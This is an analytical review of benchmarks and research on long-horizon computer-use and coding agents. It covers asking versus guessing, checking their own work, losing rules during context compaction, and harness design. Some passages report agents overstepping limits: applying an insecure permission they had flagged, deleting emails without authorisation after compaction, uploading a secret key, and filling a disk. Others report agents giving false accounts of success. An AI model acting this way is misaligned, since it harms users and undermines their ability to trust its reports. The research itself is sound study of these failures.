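Most of these results are for models that others have since overtaken. The Gaia2 scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and the labelled OSWorld 2.0 runs date from its launch in June 2026. Yutori noted on 3 September that the benchmark's official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June.

Higher overall scores don't show that newer agents handle updates better. The ten changing tasks make up 9.3% of OSWorld 2.0, so completing all ten instead of three would raise an agent's overall score by only about 6.5 percentage points. The 45 or so tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 completed could include all ten or none. Snorkel AI's page on *OSWorld 2.0* still mentions missed updates and stale plans as a common pattern, but it doesn't break down the newer scores by type of difficulty.

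ClawArena compares several models in the same harness, OpenClaw. GPT-5.5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly, compared with 70.3% for GPT-5.1, 65.9% for GPT-5.2 and 71.2% for GPT-5.4. Scores improved somewhat, but not with every version, and they include questions that don't depend on an update. The harness mattered more than the model's generation, as GPT-5.5 scored only 59.3% in Claude Code.

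The most recent related results are Snorkel AI's listed scores for SlopCode Bench, which tests coding agents as software requirements change. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32.1%, GPT-6 Astra 31.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 29.6%. Low scores on coding tasks can have many causes besides changing requirements, so these figures don't establish whether current computer-use agents miss messages. However, they make it hard to assume that the newest models have solved the problem of revising earlier work.

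## Guessing instead of asking, and finishing without checking

An agent that has lost a constraint or missed a message can still finish the task correctly by rereading the instruction, asking the user, or comparing its result with the request before it stops. A wrong location in an expense claim takes a few clicks to fix while the form is open, but is much harder to fix after the agent has submitted it. *OSWorld 2.0* lists guessing instead of asking and skipping verification among agents' main failures, and both remove a chance to catch an earlier mistake.

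### The visa form

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a student applying for the first time wants help with a DS-2019 application, which is part of getting a US exchange visa. The documents are on the desktop, and the student asks the agent to make sure there are no issues before submitting. One document is a bank certificate for $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The application site warns that it rejects applications with too little financial evidence.

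Claude Opus 4.7 filled in all nine questionnaires and stopped before signing the final statement. At step 283, it sent the simulated user a summary of its progress, the $6,000 shortfall and the site's warning, and asked for an updated certificate. When one arrived, the agent noticed that the file was in a hidden folder with a random name, and that its account number, period and deposit date matched the old certificate. It raised this with the user before continuing.

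The strange folder probably came from how the benchmark delivers the file, so the agent may have been questioning a quirk of the test. A careful human assistant might still have asked why the same deposit had two different balances.

Weaker agents submitted the application without the missing evidence. The submission alone doesn't show whether an agent overlooked the shortfall or noticed it and submitted anyway. But the student had asked for a careful review, so this should have been one of the easier cases for stopping to ask.

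Only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks have the label for asking the user. Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each completed one of the six, while MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus completed none. Opus 4.7 would probably have completed two if the evaluator had not wrongly rejected part of its visa application.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that Opus 4.7 is better than GPT-5.5 at judging when to ask, because Opus 4.7's partial score on these tasks was 52.0% and GPT-5.5's was 43.1%. There are only six tasks, so a difference of about 53 points on one of them would produce that gap. Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model overall, scored 51.9%, almost the same as Opus 4.7. The visa run shows that an agent can handle this situation well, but six tasks are weak evidence of how often agents do.

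### Pressing on regardless

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, built BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks on OSWorld in which an agent should hesitate. The tasks test for what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context, with 30 tasks for each of three patterns of this behavior. A model judge marked whether each of nine agents showed an intention to take the undesirable action, and whether it carried it out.

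| Pattern | Example | Intended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Sharing an agenda with colleagues when the file also contains private notes | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Assuming under ambiguity | Running "the script" that tidies a folder when there are two, and deleting every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing contradictory or impossible goals | "Protecting" confidential files by giving everyone full access | 87.4% | 28.9% |
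| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The ambiguous tasks are most similar to the visa form, because the agent could inspect both scripts or ask which one the user meant. Claude Opus 4 guessed or made a similar assumption in 56.7% of them, the lowest rate of the nine models, and GPT-5 did so in 86.6%. Two small models rarely completed the bad actions they planned in any category, mostly because they weren't capable enough.

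Shayegani and colleagues tested two additional prompts. The first told the agent to consider safety, feasibility and context, and the second also told it to pause and reflect before each step. With the second prompt, GPT-4.1's overall rate of bad intentions fell from 84.4% to 44.4%, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. Most other models improved less, and one small model got slightly worse.

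In some of the remaining failures, the agent had already recognised the problem, which suggests why a reminder to look for problems isn't enough. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a permission setting was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then applied the insecure one anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition would not fit on a 54 GB disk, but decided to go ahead because the user had asked for it.

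The 80.8% doesn't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier. Continuing is a mistake in every task, so BLIND-ACT can't show whether the prompts also made agents hesitate over harmless requests.

### What a question costs

An agent that asked about every detail would rarely guess wrong, but its user might as well do the job. A simple rule is to ask when

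*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* is the time a wrong guess would waste, and *c* is the time the question takes from the user. If a guess has a 10% chance of ruining two hours of work, its expected cost is 12 minutes, which justifies a five-minute interruption. If the user could correct the mistake in one minute, the expected cost is six seconds and the agent should just guess.

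Whether to ask also depends on what other work the agent has. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either keep searching for a missing fact or ask a person whose attention is limited. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed and uses time the agent could have spent on other work. Asking right away can therefore be better when the agent has work that doesn't depend on the answer.

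Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both kinds of error, asking too little and asking too much. They took 300 coding and database tasks and removed or muddled an average of 3.8 necessary facts in each. The agent could ask a simulated helper, which answered only questions about those gaps. The score combines two quantities:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

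recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The table gives the results on database queries, where each model had three attempts and needed to succeed once.

| Model | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
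|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

The two GPT models mostly failed to ask. Gemini asked enough to resolve more than half the gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. No model passed more than 9.4% of the software engineering tasks when it had to ask.

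The fall in pass rates makes the models look worse at asking questions than they were, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap would pass a task with four gaps only about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Even so, Opus 4.6 missed almost two gaps in five, although roughly half or more of its questions were useful.

Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve this, because the agent has to begin the work to discover some of what is missing. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the request but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, the agent filling in the visa form could learn of the shortfall only by comparing the certificate with the programme's cost.

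### Newer models and better questions

More recent tests on websites suggest that agents still ask rarely and often ask about the wrong thing. For *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 74 web tasks in the words of different simulated users, who might leave out a requirement or add one. They tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On average, the models met 68.9% of a task's original requirements when given the original wording, but only 44.1% when given the rewritten requests.

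The agents could ask up to five questions per task. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, or about one every five or six runs. Only 24% of those questions were about something the user had left out.

Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask the user at least one question before acting didn't help. Its completion rate on rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with the original wording, the rate dropped from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't in the task. That drop is partly due to a flaw in the simulation, though a real user may also invent a preference when asked an unnecessary question.

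Asking the user questions could have prevented only some of these losses. In 59.9% of the runs that scored lower after the rewriting, the agent acted on what the user had mentioned and still got a requirement wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because the user had never mentioned something. In another 11.2%, the agent rightly stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, but the original scoring program counted the unsent result as a failure.

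Agents can also pass a task by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which gives agents images from a user's point of view as well as a browser, includes 28 tasks where the agent may need to ask which item the user means. Reviewers checked whether the agent in each successful run had enough information when it chose. In 55 of the 64 successes by Terra, Gemini and Doubao, the agent guessed while at least two interpretations were still plausible. Each run counted as a pass because the final state was correct. OSWorld 2.0 also scores the final state, so a lucky guess there would get the same score as a correct choice made after asking the user.

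Agents prompted to ask more questions tend to guess less but interrupt the user more. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that know some of the user's history, adding a separate clarification phase raised task success and the share of necessary questions asked. It also lowered precision, so users had to answer more unnecessary questions.

Training may do better. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to judge when a question is worth asking. Its agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model with a reward based on Ask-F1, which improved both its questions and its pass rate, including in a domain it had not trained on. Neither result comes from long desktop tasks.

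### Stopping before the work is done

OSWorld 2.0 labels a run "premature stop / false done" when the agent stopped with important work remaining, doubts unresolved or the result insufficiently checked. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and people checked them.

| Model | Tasks not completed | Premature stop or false success | Seriously short of steps or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 103 | 81 (75.0%) | 34 |
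| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 84 (77.8%) | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 90 (83.3%) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93 | 86 (79.6%) | 26 |

The rates of 75% to 83% aren't strong evidence of carelessness, because they follow largely from the failure rate. An agent that fails without running out of steps must have stopped while something was wrong, which is nearly the label's definition. GPT-5.5 had 93 such failures and 90 labels, and Sonnet 4.6 had 85 failures and 84 labels.

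Most agents had enough steps left to check their work. GPT-5.5 used an average of 95 of the 500 steps allowed, so it could have gone through the whole result again in almost every task.

Li and colleagues measured false reports more directly by comparing each agent's final reply with what it had achieved. Among runs that scored lower after the rewriting, the reply misrepresented the outcome in 45% of information tasks and 26% of action tasks. False reports probably matter more to users than accurate ones, because users may not look any further. In failed action tasks where the agent hadn't stopped at the user's request, simulated users believed the job was done 55% of the time after a false report and 41% after an accurate one.

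In OSWorld 2.0's activity records, verification took up 9.8% of five-step windows across the launch models, slightly less than carrying out actions (10.1%). Recovery and repair took under 7%. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task, so 3% is about ten steps.

Ten steps might be plenty to correct a form field, so the low share doesn't by itself prove neglect. *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that more monitoring and self-repair would bring disproportionately large gains, but its experiments don't test this.

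### Why a noticed fault stays

The recorded runs suggest several reasons why an agent may see a problem and not fix it, one of which is that it considers the problem irrelevant to the task. In the run where Claude Sonnet 4.6 uploaded a secret access key, it printed a file of credentials at step 36 and dismissed them as "not relevant". At step 56, it saw the key again in the project's code and treated it as part of how the program worked. Near the end, at step 391, it opened the online repository to confirm that the files were there. This check was bound to pass because the file containing the key was one of the files it expected to find.

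Agents also tend to check what is easy to check. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a user who is afraid of spiders wants them blacked out in a video-game clip without changing its length. The agent verified the clip's duration and number of frames, which a command can report exactly. But about 8.5 seconds in, it had covered the right side of the picture when the spider was on the left. Catching such errors requires looking closely at many frames, and the agent had used only a small sample of them to place its masks. It scored 0.69 on the task.

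Fixing a problem sometimes delays visible progress. An agent working on an audio task noticed that only 398 MB of disk space remained, but it downloaded 372 MB of files anyway and filled the disk. Freeing some space or asking the user first would have delayed the task.

An agent may also try to fix an error and fail. In the metal-bracket task, the agent compared its 3D model with the reference picture and rewrote its script twice, but still exported a model with the wrong cylinder diameter. Telling it to check its work would have helped little, because it was already checking and couldn't see or correct the remaining error.

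### Checking, catching and repairing

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, separated these steps in runs of ten models on 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands. For each run, they identified when the agent first had a complete solution, replayed its commands up to that point on a fresh machine and graded the result. They could then tell whether the agent had judged that solution correctly in its first round of checks.

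| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Average of ten models | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time without being told to. When the first checks found no fault, though, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. The strongest models caught a smaller share of their errors than the small Qwen model did, presumably because their remaining errors were harder to spot, but they fixed far more of the ones they caught.

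Checking helped, since average success rose by about 25 points between the first solution and the last, equivalent to fixing about 37% of the wrong first solutions.

Agents probably find it harder to check their own work in desktop tasks than in coding. A program that fails to run usually prints an error, but an expense form accepts the wrong location without showing one. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that work through the screen with agents that use commands, describes screen-based agents that completed a plausible series of clicks and declared success without checking the exported file or saved settings.

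Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models to check their work better. Each model produced a first solution, a stronger model took over to verify and repair it, and the smaller model learned from that continuation. Success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Training on the stronger model's complete runs helped less, perhaps because those runs contained few of the mistakes that the smaller models make.

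### A check before the agent may stop

A harness can also prevent an agent from finishing until its work passes a check. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) turns the user's instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen when the task is complete. At each step, the agent compares the screen with the list. When it judges that every condition is met, a separate model call reviews the original instruction, the current screen and the recent trajectory. If this review finds that evidence is missing, it identifies the gap and the agent has to continue.

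On OSWorld's short tasks, the full system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.67% of tasks, and removing this check lowered that to 68.81%, a difference of about ten tasks. Adding the check to another agent, CoAct-1, raised its score on a subset of tasks by 3.78 points. Both gains are small enough that luck could account for part of them. The full system also did no better than Sonnet 4.6 did without the check in XLANG Lab's official tests (72.1%), so the check may have partly made up for weaknesses elsewhere in the harness.

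A stricter judge would catch more false claims of success, but it would also make agents revisit work that was already correct. *CANDID* (2026) includes such a judge, which runs only when the agent proposes to stop and rejects any ambiguous claim.

These checks should work best when the instruction contains the requirements and the screen shows the result. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a visible proxy for anything the screen doesn't show directly. In a long task, the judge could detect that the agent had forgotten a file name given in the instruction. It would be less likely to detect that the agent had forgotten a budget limit from a chat message 200 steps earlier, because it reviews only the recent part of the trajectory.

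## Why agents lose track, and what has been tried against it

An agent may ignore a budget limit it read 200 steps ago for several reasons. The harness may have deleted the message that stated the limit from the model's input, or the message may still be there but followed by a lot of other text. The agent's earlier mistakes may be influencing what it does, or the limit may have changed in a channel that the agent hasn't reopened. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

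In all four cases, the problem is what the model receives at each step. That input is the model's only access to what happened before, unless the agent reopens a file or a web page.

### Compaction can delete a rule

A long run can produce more text and images than fit in the context window. Most harnesses then compact the record by asking a model to summarise the work so far, deleting the original and continuing from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) explains that this usually happens when the window is 90% to 95% full. The *StateAct* harness (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) also removes old screenshots at that point. An account number that appeared only on the screen is then lost unless the model has written it down.

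*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the summary alone that something was left out. An agent that has lost the rule "ask before deleting" therefore has no reason to look for it.

Salle and colleagues measured how many rules agents' summaries lose on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without its source code. The opening message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The researchers ran three models in OpenCode, a harness whose summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Another model then checked which rules each summary still contained. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

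The average loss across the models rose from 0.92 rules at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. A model writes each summary from the previous one, so it has no obvious way to recover a lost rule. But part of the rise may reflect which models produced the later summaries. Models that compact often supply more of them, and the two GPT models, which lost the most rules, compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold.

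Forcing earlier and more frequent compaction hardly affected the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These agents could recover the goal and their progress from their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Losing the rules doesn't explain the cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. After its context was compacted into a summary at 100,000 tokens, the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted it to resume but didn't authorise any deletion. The agent had deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them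 afterwards. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

When the researchers repeated the rule after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so losing the rule caused at least part of the harm. The reminder may not have been enough in those 13 sessions because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

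Estimates of how often compaction loses a rule vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries and other shortened histories kept only 17% of constraints on average, but they mostly used open-weight models, and they made two of their three kinds of test history by joining separate conversations. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of 269 constraints, which is probably closer to what users of current coding agents experience. The summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can keep working without the last two kinds, which may be why a summarising model drops them more often.

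All this evidence comes from agents that work through text. On OSWorld 2.0, an agent can usually reopen a guideline or email it has forgotten, and some harnesses keep the user's original instruction outside the summary. Compaction is a well-tested cause of lost rules, but its share of the failures on OSWorld 2.0 is unknown. The rules most at risk are probably those that a user mentions in conversation but that aren't in any file.

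### Later material can crowd out a rule

A rule can also lose its effect while it is still in the context window. The best evidence remains Shen and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule much more often after a long conversation unless the user repeated the rule. Even the long conversations were far too short to require compaction.

The usual explanation is that a model spreads its attention over everything in the context window, so an early sentence has less influence as the window fills. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only behaviour, not attention.

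Summarising is another test, because the model has to read the whole history. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model attends poorly to a 96,000-token history when summarising it, and produces short, inconsistent summaries. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues placed the same constraint at the start, middle or end of a history. Most of the summarising models kept it more often when it came near the end, close to the request for a summary. The amount of text was the same each time, so a shortage of space in the summary can't explain the difference. However, the pattern didn't hold for histories full of tool calls, which are the most similar to computer use.

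If clutter makes an agent less likely to follow a rule, deleting old material could help the agent as well as harm it. Salle and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. In their own experiments, similar pruning did about as well as ordinary summarising.

### An agent's mistakes can lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models both the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models became more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own errors from earlier turns, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. The length of the context didn't fully account for this. Using a larger model didn't reduce the effect, but letting the model reason before answering did.

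Most current agents reason before they act. In the launch runs for *OSWorld 2.0*, only Qwen 3.7-Plus had reasoning switched off. Self-conditioning is therefore probably weaker now than in the models that showed it most clearly. But recent models can drift from their goal when given a weaker agent's history, which suggests that self-conditioning may not have gone away.

Some computer-use runs look like cases of self-conditioning. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen 3.7-Plus that was using Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. The agent recognised that a dialogue box wasn't responding, then kept trying the same interaction for more than 400 steps. The long record of failed attempts may have made another attempt the most likely continuation, or the model may have been unable to find another way to get the data. Researchers could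 test the first explanation by removing the failed attempts from the record and letting the agent continue. Without such a test, the role of self-conditioning in computer use is conjecture.

### Nothing makes the agent look

A chat message that arrives in another tab may not change the next screenshot. The agent can find it by polling, which means reopening the channel from time to time, or a notification can deliver it. The standard loop doesn't require polling, so the agent checks only if the model decides to.

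The same gap affects information other than messages. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that kept using outdated column names in its database queries because it never rechecked the database's structure.

The gap follows from the design of the loop, but it's uncertain how many failures the gap causes, because *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't compare runs of the same task with different ways of delivering the message.

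### What happens as tasks get longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* examines length more directly by extending tasks in controlled steps. Wang and colleagues measure a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, *H*\*, the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent needs to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, even if an inefficient agent takes 50 actions to do it.

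The researchers lengthened operating-system and database tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as extra permission checks. For websites and simulated robots, they joined *k* separate tasks into one, which gives

*H*\*(joined task) = *H*\*₁ + *H*\*₂ + … + *H*\*ₖ + ε

where ε is the number of extra actions needed to switch between the parts and check them.

The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 held up fairly well through the first extensions, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early in the website tasks and later in the operating-system and database tasks. Outside the robot tasks, the gap between the two models narrowed after the drop, as both approached failure.

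If mistakes were independent, an agent that completes one task 80% of the time would complete two joined tasks 64% of the time, three 51% and four 41%, so each added task would lower the success rate by less than the one before. A plateau followed by a steep drop suggests instead that the parts interfere with one another, perhaps because the agent loses track of one while it works on the next. The curve could also drop steeply if the added steps were harder than the original ones.

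Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and memory failures become the dominant types of failure as tasks get longer. Their main breakdown of failures supports this only weakly, because it combines tasks of every length. They also describe forgetting, lost context and accumulated errors as rare on short tasks, but this is partly true by definition, because a short task gives the agent little history to forget.

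Both models are now old, but newer ones also struggle with long tasks, even when they don't have to read a screen. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, on 46 command-line tasks with a limit of 90 minutes each. Only 50 of the 782 runs earned at least 95% of the credit, and another 90 earned between 75% and 95%. The researchers blame running out of time, stopping too early and poor checking. The time limit means the results somewhat understate the models' ability, since MiniMax M3 used the full 90 minutes on average.

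### Keeping rules and progress outside the conversation

One way to protect the user's constraints during compaction is to store them separately from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any constraints into a list. The harness then attached the list to the end of the summary. The table gives averages over several summarising methods.

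| Type of history | Constraints kept, summary alone | Constraints kept, list | Rule followed, summary alone | Rule followed, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Online research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Conversation | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Each test of whether a model followed the rule had two possible answers, so 54% is close to guessing. The improvement is still very large, and making the list took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Because the list comes after the summary, it also serves as a recent reminder, which might help with rules the model would otherwise overlook as later material builds up.

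The list would help less with OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task. The small model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a spending cap posted in a chat channel or written in a guideline. It also adds constraints without removing old ones, so even if the list included the cap, it could contain both the $1,000 cap and the $2,000 cap that replaced it.

The system by Ma and colleagues keeps a fuller record and divides the work among three roles. A manager maintains a written list of requirements, files produced and facts discovered, but can't see or operate the computer. It gives one subtask at a time to an executor, which starts with a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything, and the manager marks a requirement completed only if the auditor has found evidence for it.

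After each subtask, the harness discards the executor's history, including its failed attempts. In the Wireshark task, later executors received a list of the missing evidence instead of 400 unsuccessful interactions, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

The best comparison uses WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line. With Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model, Claude Code completed 59 tasks alone and 92 when LongHorizon-Harness ran it as its executor. The harness also used 2.3 times as many tokens, so extra attempts may account for some of the gain. They can't account for all of the system's gains, because on Terminal-Bench 2.1 it raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens. These comparisons add the written record, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so they don't show which helped most.

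### Adding a separate verifier

In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested some parts of a harness separately. OneDayAgent splits an everyday request into up to six subtasks and keeps a compressed memory of the results. At the end, a verifier compares the finished work with the original request, and the agent repairs any faults the verifier finds. They ran four versions on the 104 tasks of AgentIF-OneDay, all with GLM-5.2 as the model.

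| Version | Score | Average time per task | Tasks with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor verification | 77.1% | 27.6 minutes | 52 |
| Splitting only | 80.4% | 38.1 minutes | 54 |
| Verification only | 80.4% | 29.7 minutes | 51 |
| Both | 82.1% | 53.6 minutes | 58 |

Verification looks like the better trade-off, with a gain of 3.3 points for about two extra minutes, but ordinary variation between runs probably explains part of that gain. The version with verification made repairs only 3.9% of the time, which would be about four of the 104 tasks. The gain is worth about 3.5 full task scores, so to produce all of it, nearly every repair would have had to turn a complete failure into a near-perfect result.

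The experiment can't measure the value of memory because Zheng and colleagues left memory on in every version. Without it, the agent overflowed its context window or lost too much information to finish.

StateAct's verifier is more independent than OneDayAgent's. It receives only the user's instruction and access to the computer, so the agent's own account of its work can't mislead it. In one calendar task, it found that the agent had saved only 8 of 14 events, although a separate copy in the downloads folder was complete. If the verifier rejects the result, the agent can try again, up to three times.

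This verifier is much better at catching missing or unsaved work than wrong values. It approved 68 of the 76 imperfect OSWorld 2.0 results that reached it, though it may also have caught faults that the agent then corrected to earn full marks. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the faults it missed to reasoning errors, which a second reading by the same kind of model may repeat.

### Checking for new messages

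Planned rechecks make an agent look for new messages when nothing else prompts it to. In a StateAct run involving 40 sales leads, the verifier worked out every lead's status again from the sources and found that one was based on a record that a newer email had superseded. The agent corrected the status and earned full marks.

A final check doesn't fix every kind of failure, though. StateAct completed three of OSWorld 2.0's ten tasks with changing requirements, no more than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did at launch. The verifier has no list of channels to reopen, so it too has to choose the right place to look.

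A simple model shows how often rechecking might be worthwhile. Suppose a run takes *n* steps, each check costs *c* steps and *m* relevant messages arrive at random times. After reading a message, the agent has to redo a share *r* of the steps it has taken since the message arrived. If it checks every *k* steps, a message waits *k*/2 steps on average, so

extra steps = *nc*/*k* + *mrk*/2

The total is smallest when *k* = √(2*nc*/*mr*). For a run of 300 steps with three-step checks, three messages and half of the affected work to redo, the best interval is about 35 steps. Checking and redoing work would each take about 26 steps, together adding about 17% to the run. That is a noticeable increase, but waiting already made up 13.9% of agents' actions in the launch runs that *OSWorld 2.0* analysed.

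An agent that can check for messages only once should do so just before saving or submitting the result. This takes three steps in the example and gives the agent a chance to see every message that has arrived by then, but it may have to redo far more work than if it had checked earlier.

### Training on long work

Some developers train models to work with shortened histories. According to Salle and colleagues, Cursor, which makes coding software, trains its Composer model to summarise its own work and continue from the summary. The MemAgent project trains a model to keep a fixed-length memory while it reads long inputs.

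Such training might explain why some models handle compaction better than others. On Salle and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.4's scores held up after 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex's began to decline after about eight. The researchers can't tell whether newer models write better summaries or have had more training in continuing from them. Luo and colleagues' work with smaller models on terminal tasks provides firmer evidence that training can improve checking.

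### Better harnesses and better models

To measure the effect of either the harness or the model, researchers have to keep the other the same. The comparisons in the table come close to this. The two figures for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic's, as listed by Steel.dev.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, to StateAct | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, completed | 20.6% | 26.9% |
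| Harness, to StateAct | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 54.8% | 61.6% |
| Harness, to LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | WeaveBench, completed | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Harness, to LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | OSWorld 2.0, completed | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Harness, to LongHorizon-Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, completed | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| Model, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Anthropic's July comparison | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 55.7% | 70.6% |
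| Model, from Qwen3.6-27B to GLM-5.2 | OneDayAgent | AgentIF-OneDay, score | 61.3% | 82.1% |

On OSWorld 2.0, the newer model raised the partial score by 14.9 points, about twice the 6.8 points that StateAct added. OneDayAgent's results also depended more on the model. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest added 20.8 points, while splitting and verification together added 5.0. WeaveBench is the main exception, since the harness added almost 29 points for a fairly weak model.

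Not all of the harness gains come from better memory, because on OSWorld 2.0 LongHorizon-Harness also gave the agent command-line tools that the original runs lacked. The Opus 4.7 comparison is based on an increase from 7 completed tasks to 12, in a subset that seems easier than the full benchmark.

StateAct's gain seems to come mainly from letting the agent read and edit files and application data with code. When Yang and colleagues made the main agent use the mouse and keyboard itself, the partial score fell to 51.3%, below the original harness's 54.8%. Removing the verifier or the memory features had a smaller effect. Working through code also helped cut the cost per task from about $72 to $7.80. But *OSWorld 2.0* treats bypassing visible interfaces as a safety concern, and direct access to application data is close to that, so some users may not want an agent to work this way.

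Sai combines several of these remedies. According to Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), it keeps task facts in program variables, summarises older material and uses separate models for verification and for finding things on the screen. Sai earned a partial score of 73.0% on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 28.25% of the tasks in its developer's own test. Because it uses a mixture of models, we can't tell how much of its score is due to the models and how much to the harness.

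A vaccine-booking task shows how storing facts in variables can help. The patient's name was spelled "Jeniffer", with one *n*. Sai saved that spelling and inserted it into every form, then reread all four booking records before finishing. GPT-5.6 Sol read the same document but typed "Jennifer" four times and didn't check its confirmation page against the source. Simular chose this example, and Sol may have defaulted to the more common spelling without forgetting the correct one. A stored value would prevent either mistake.

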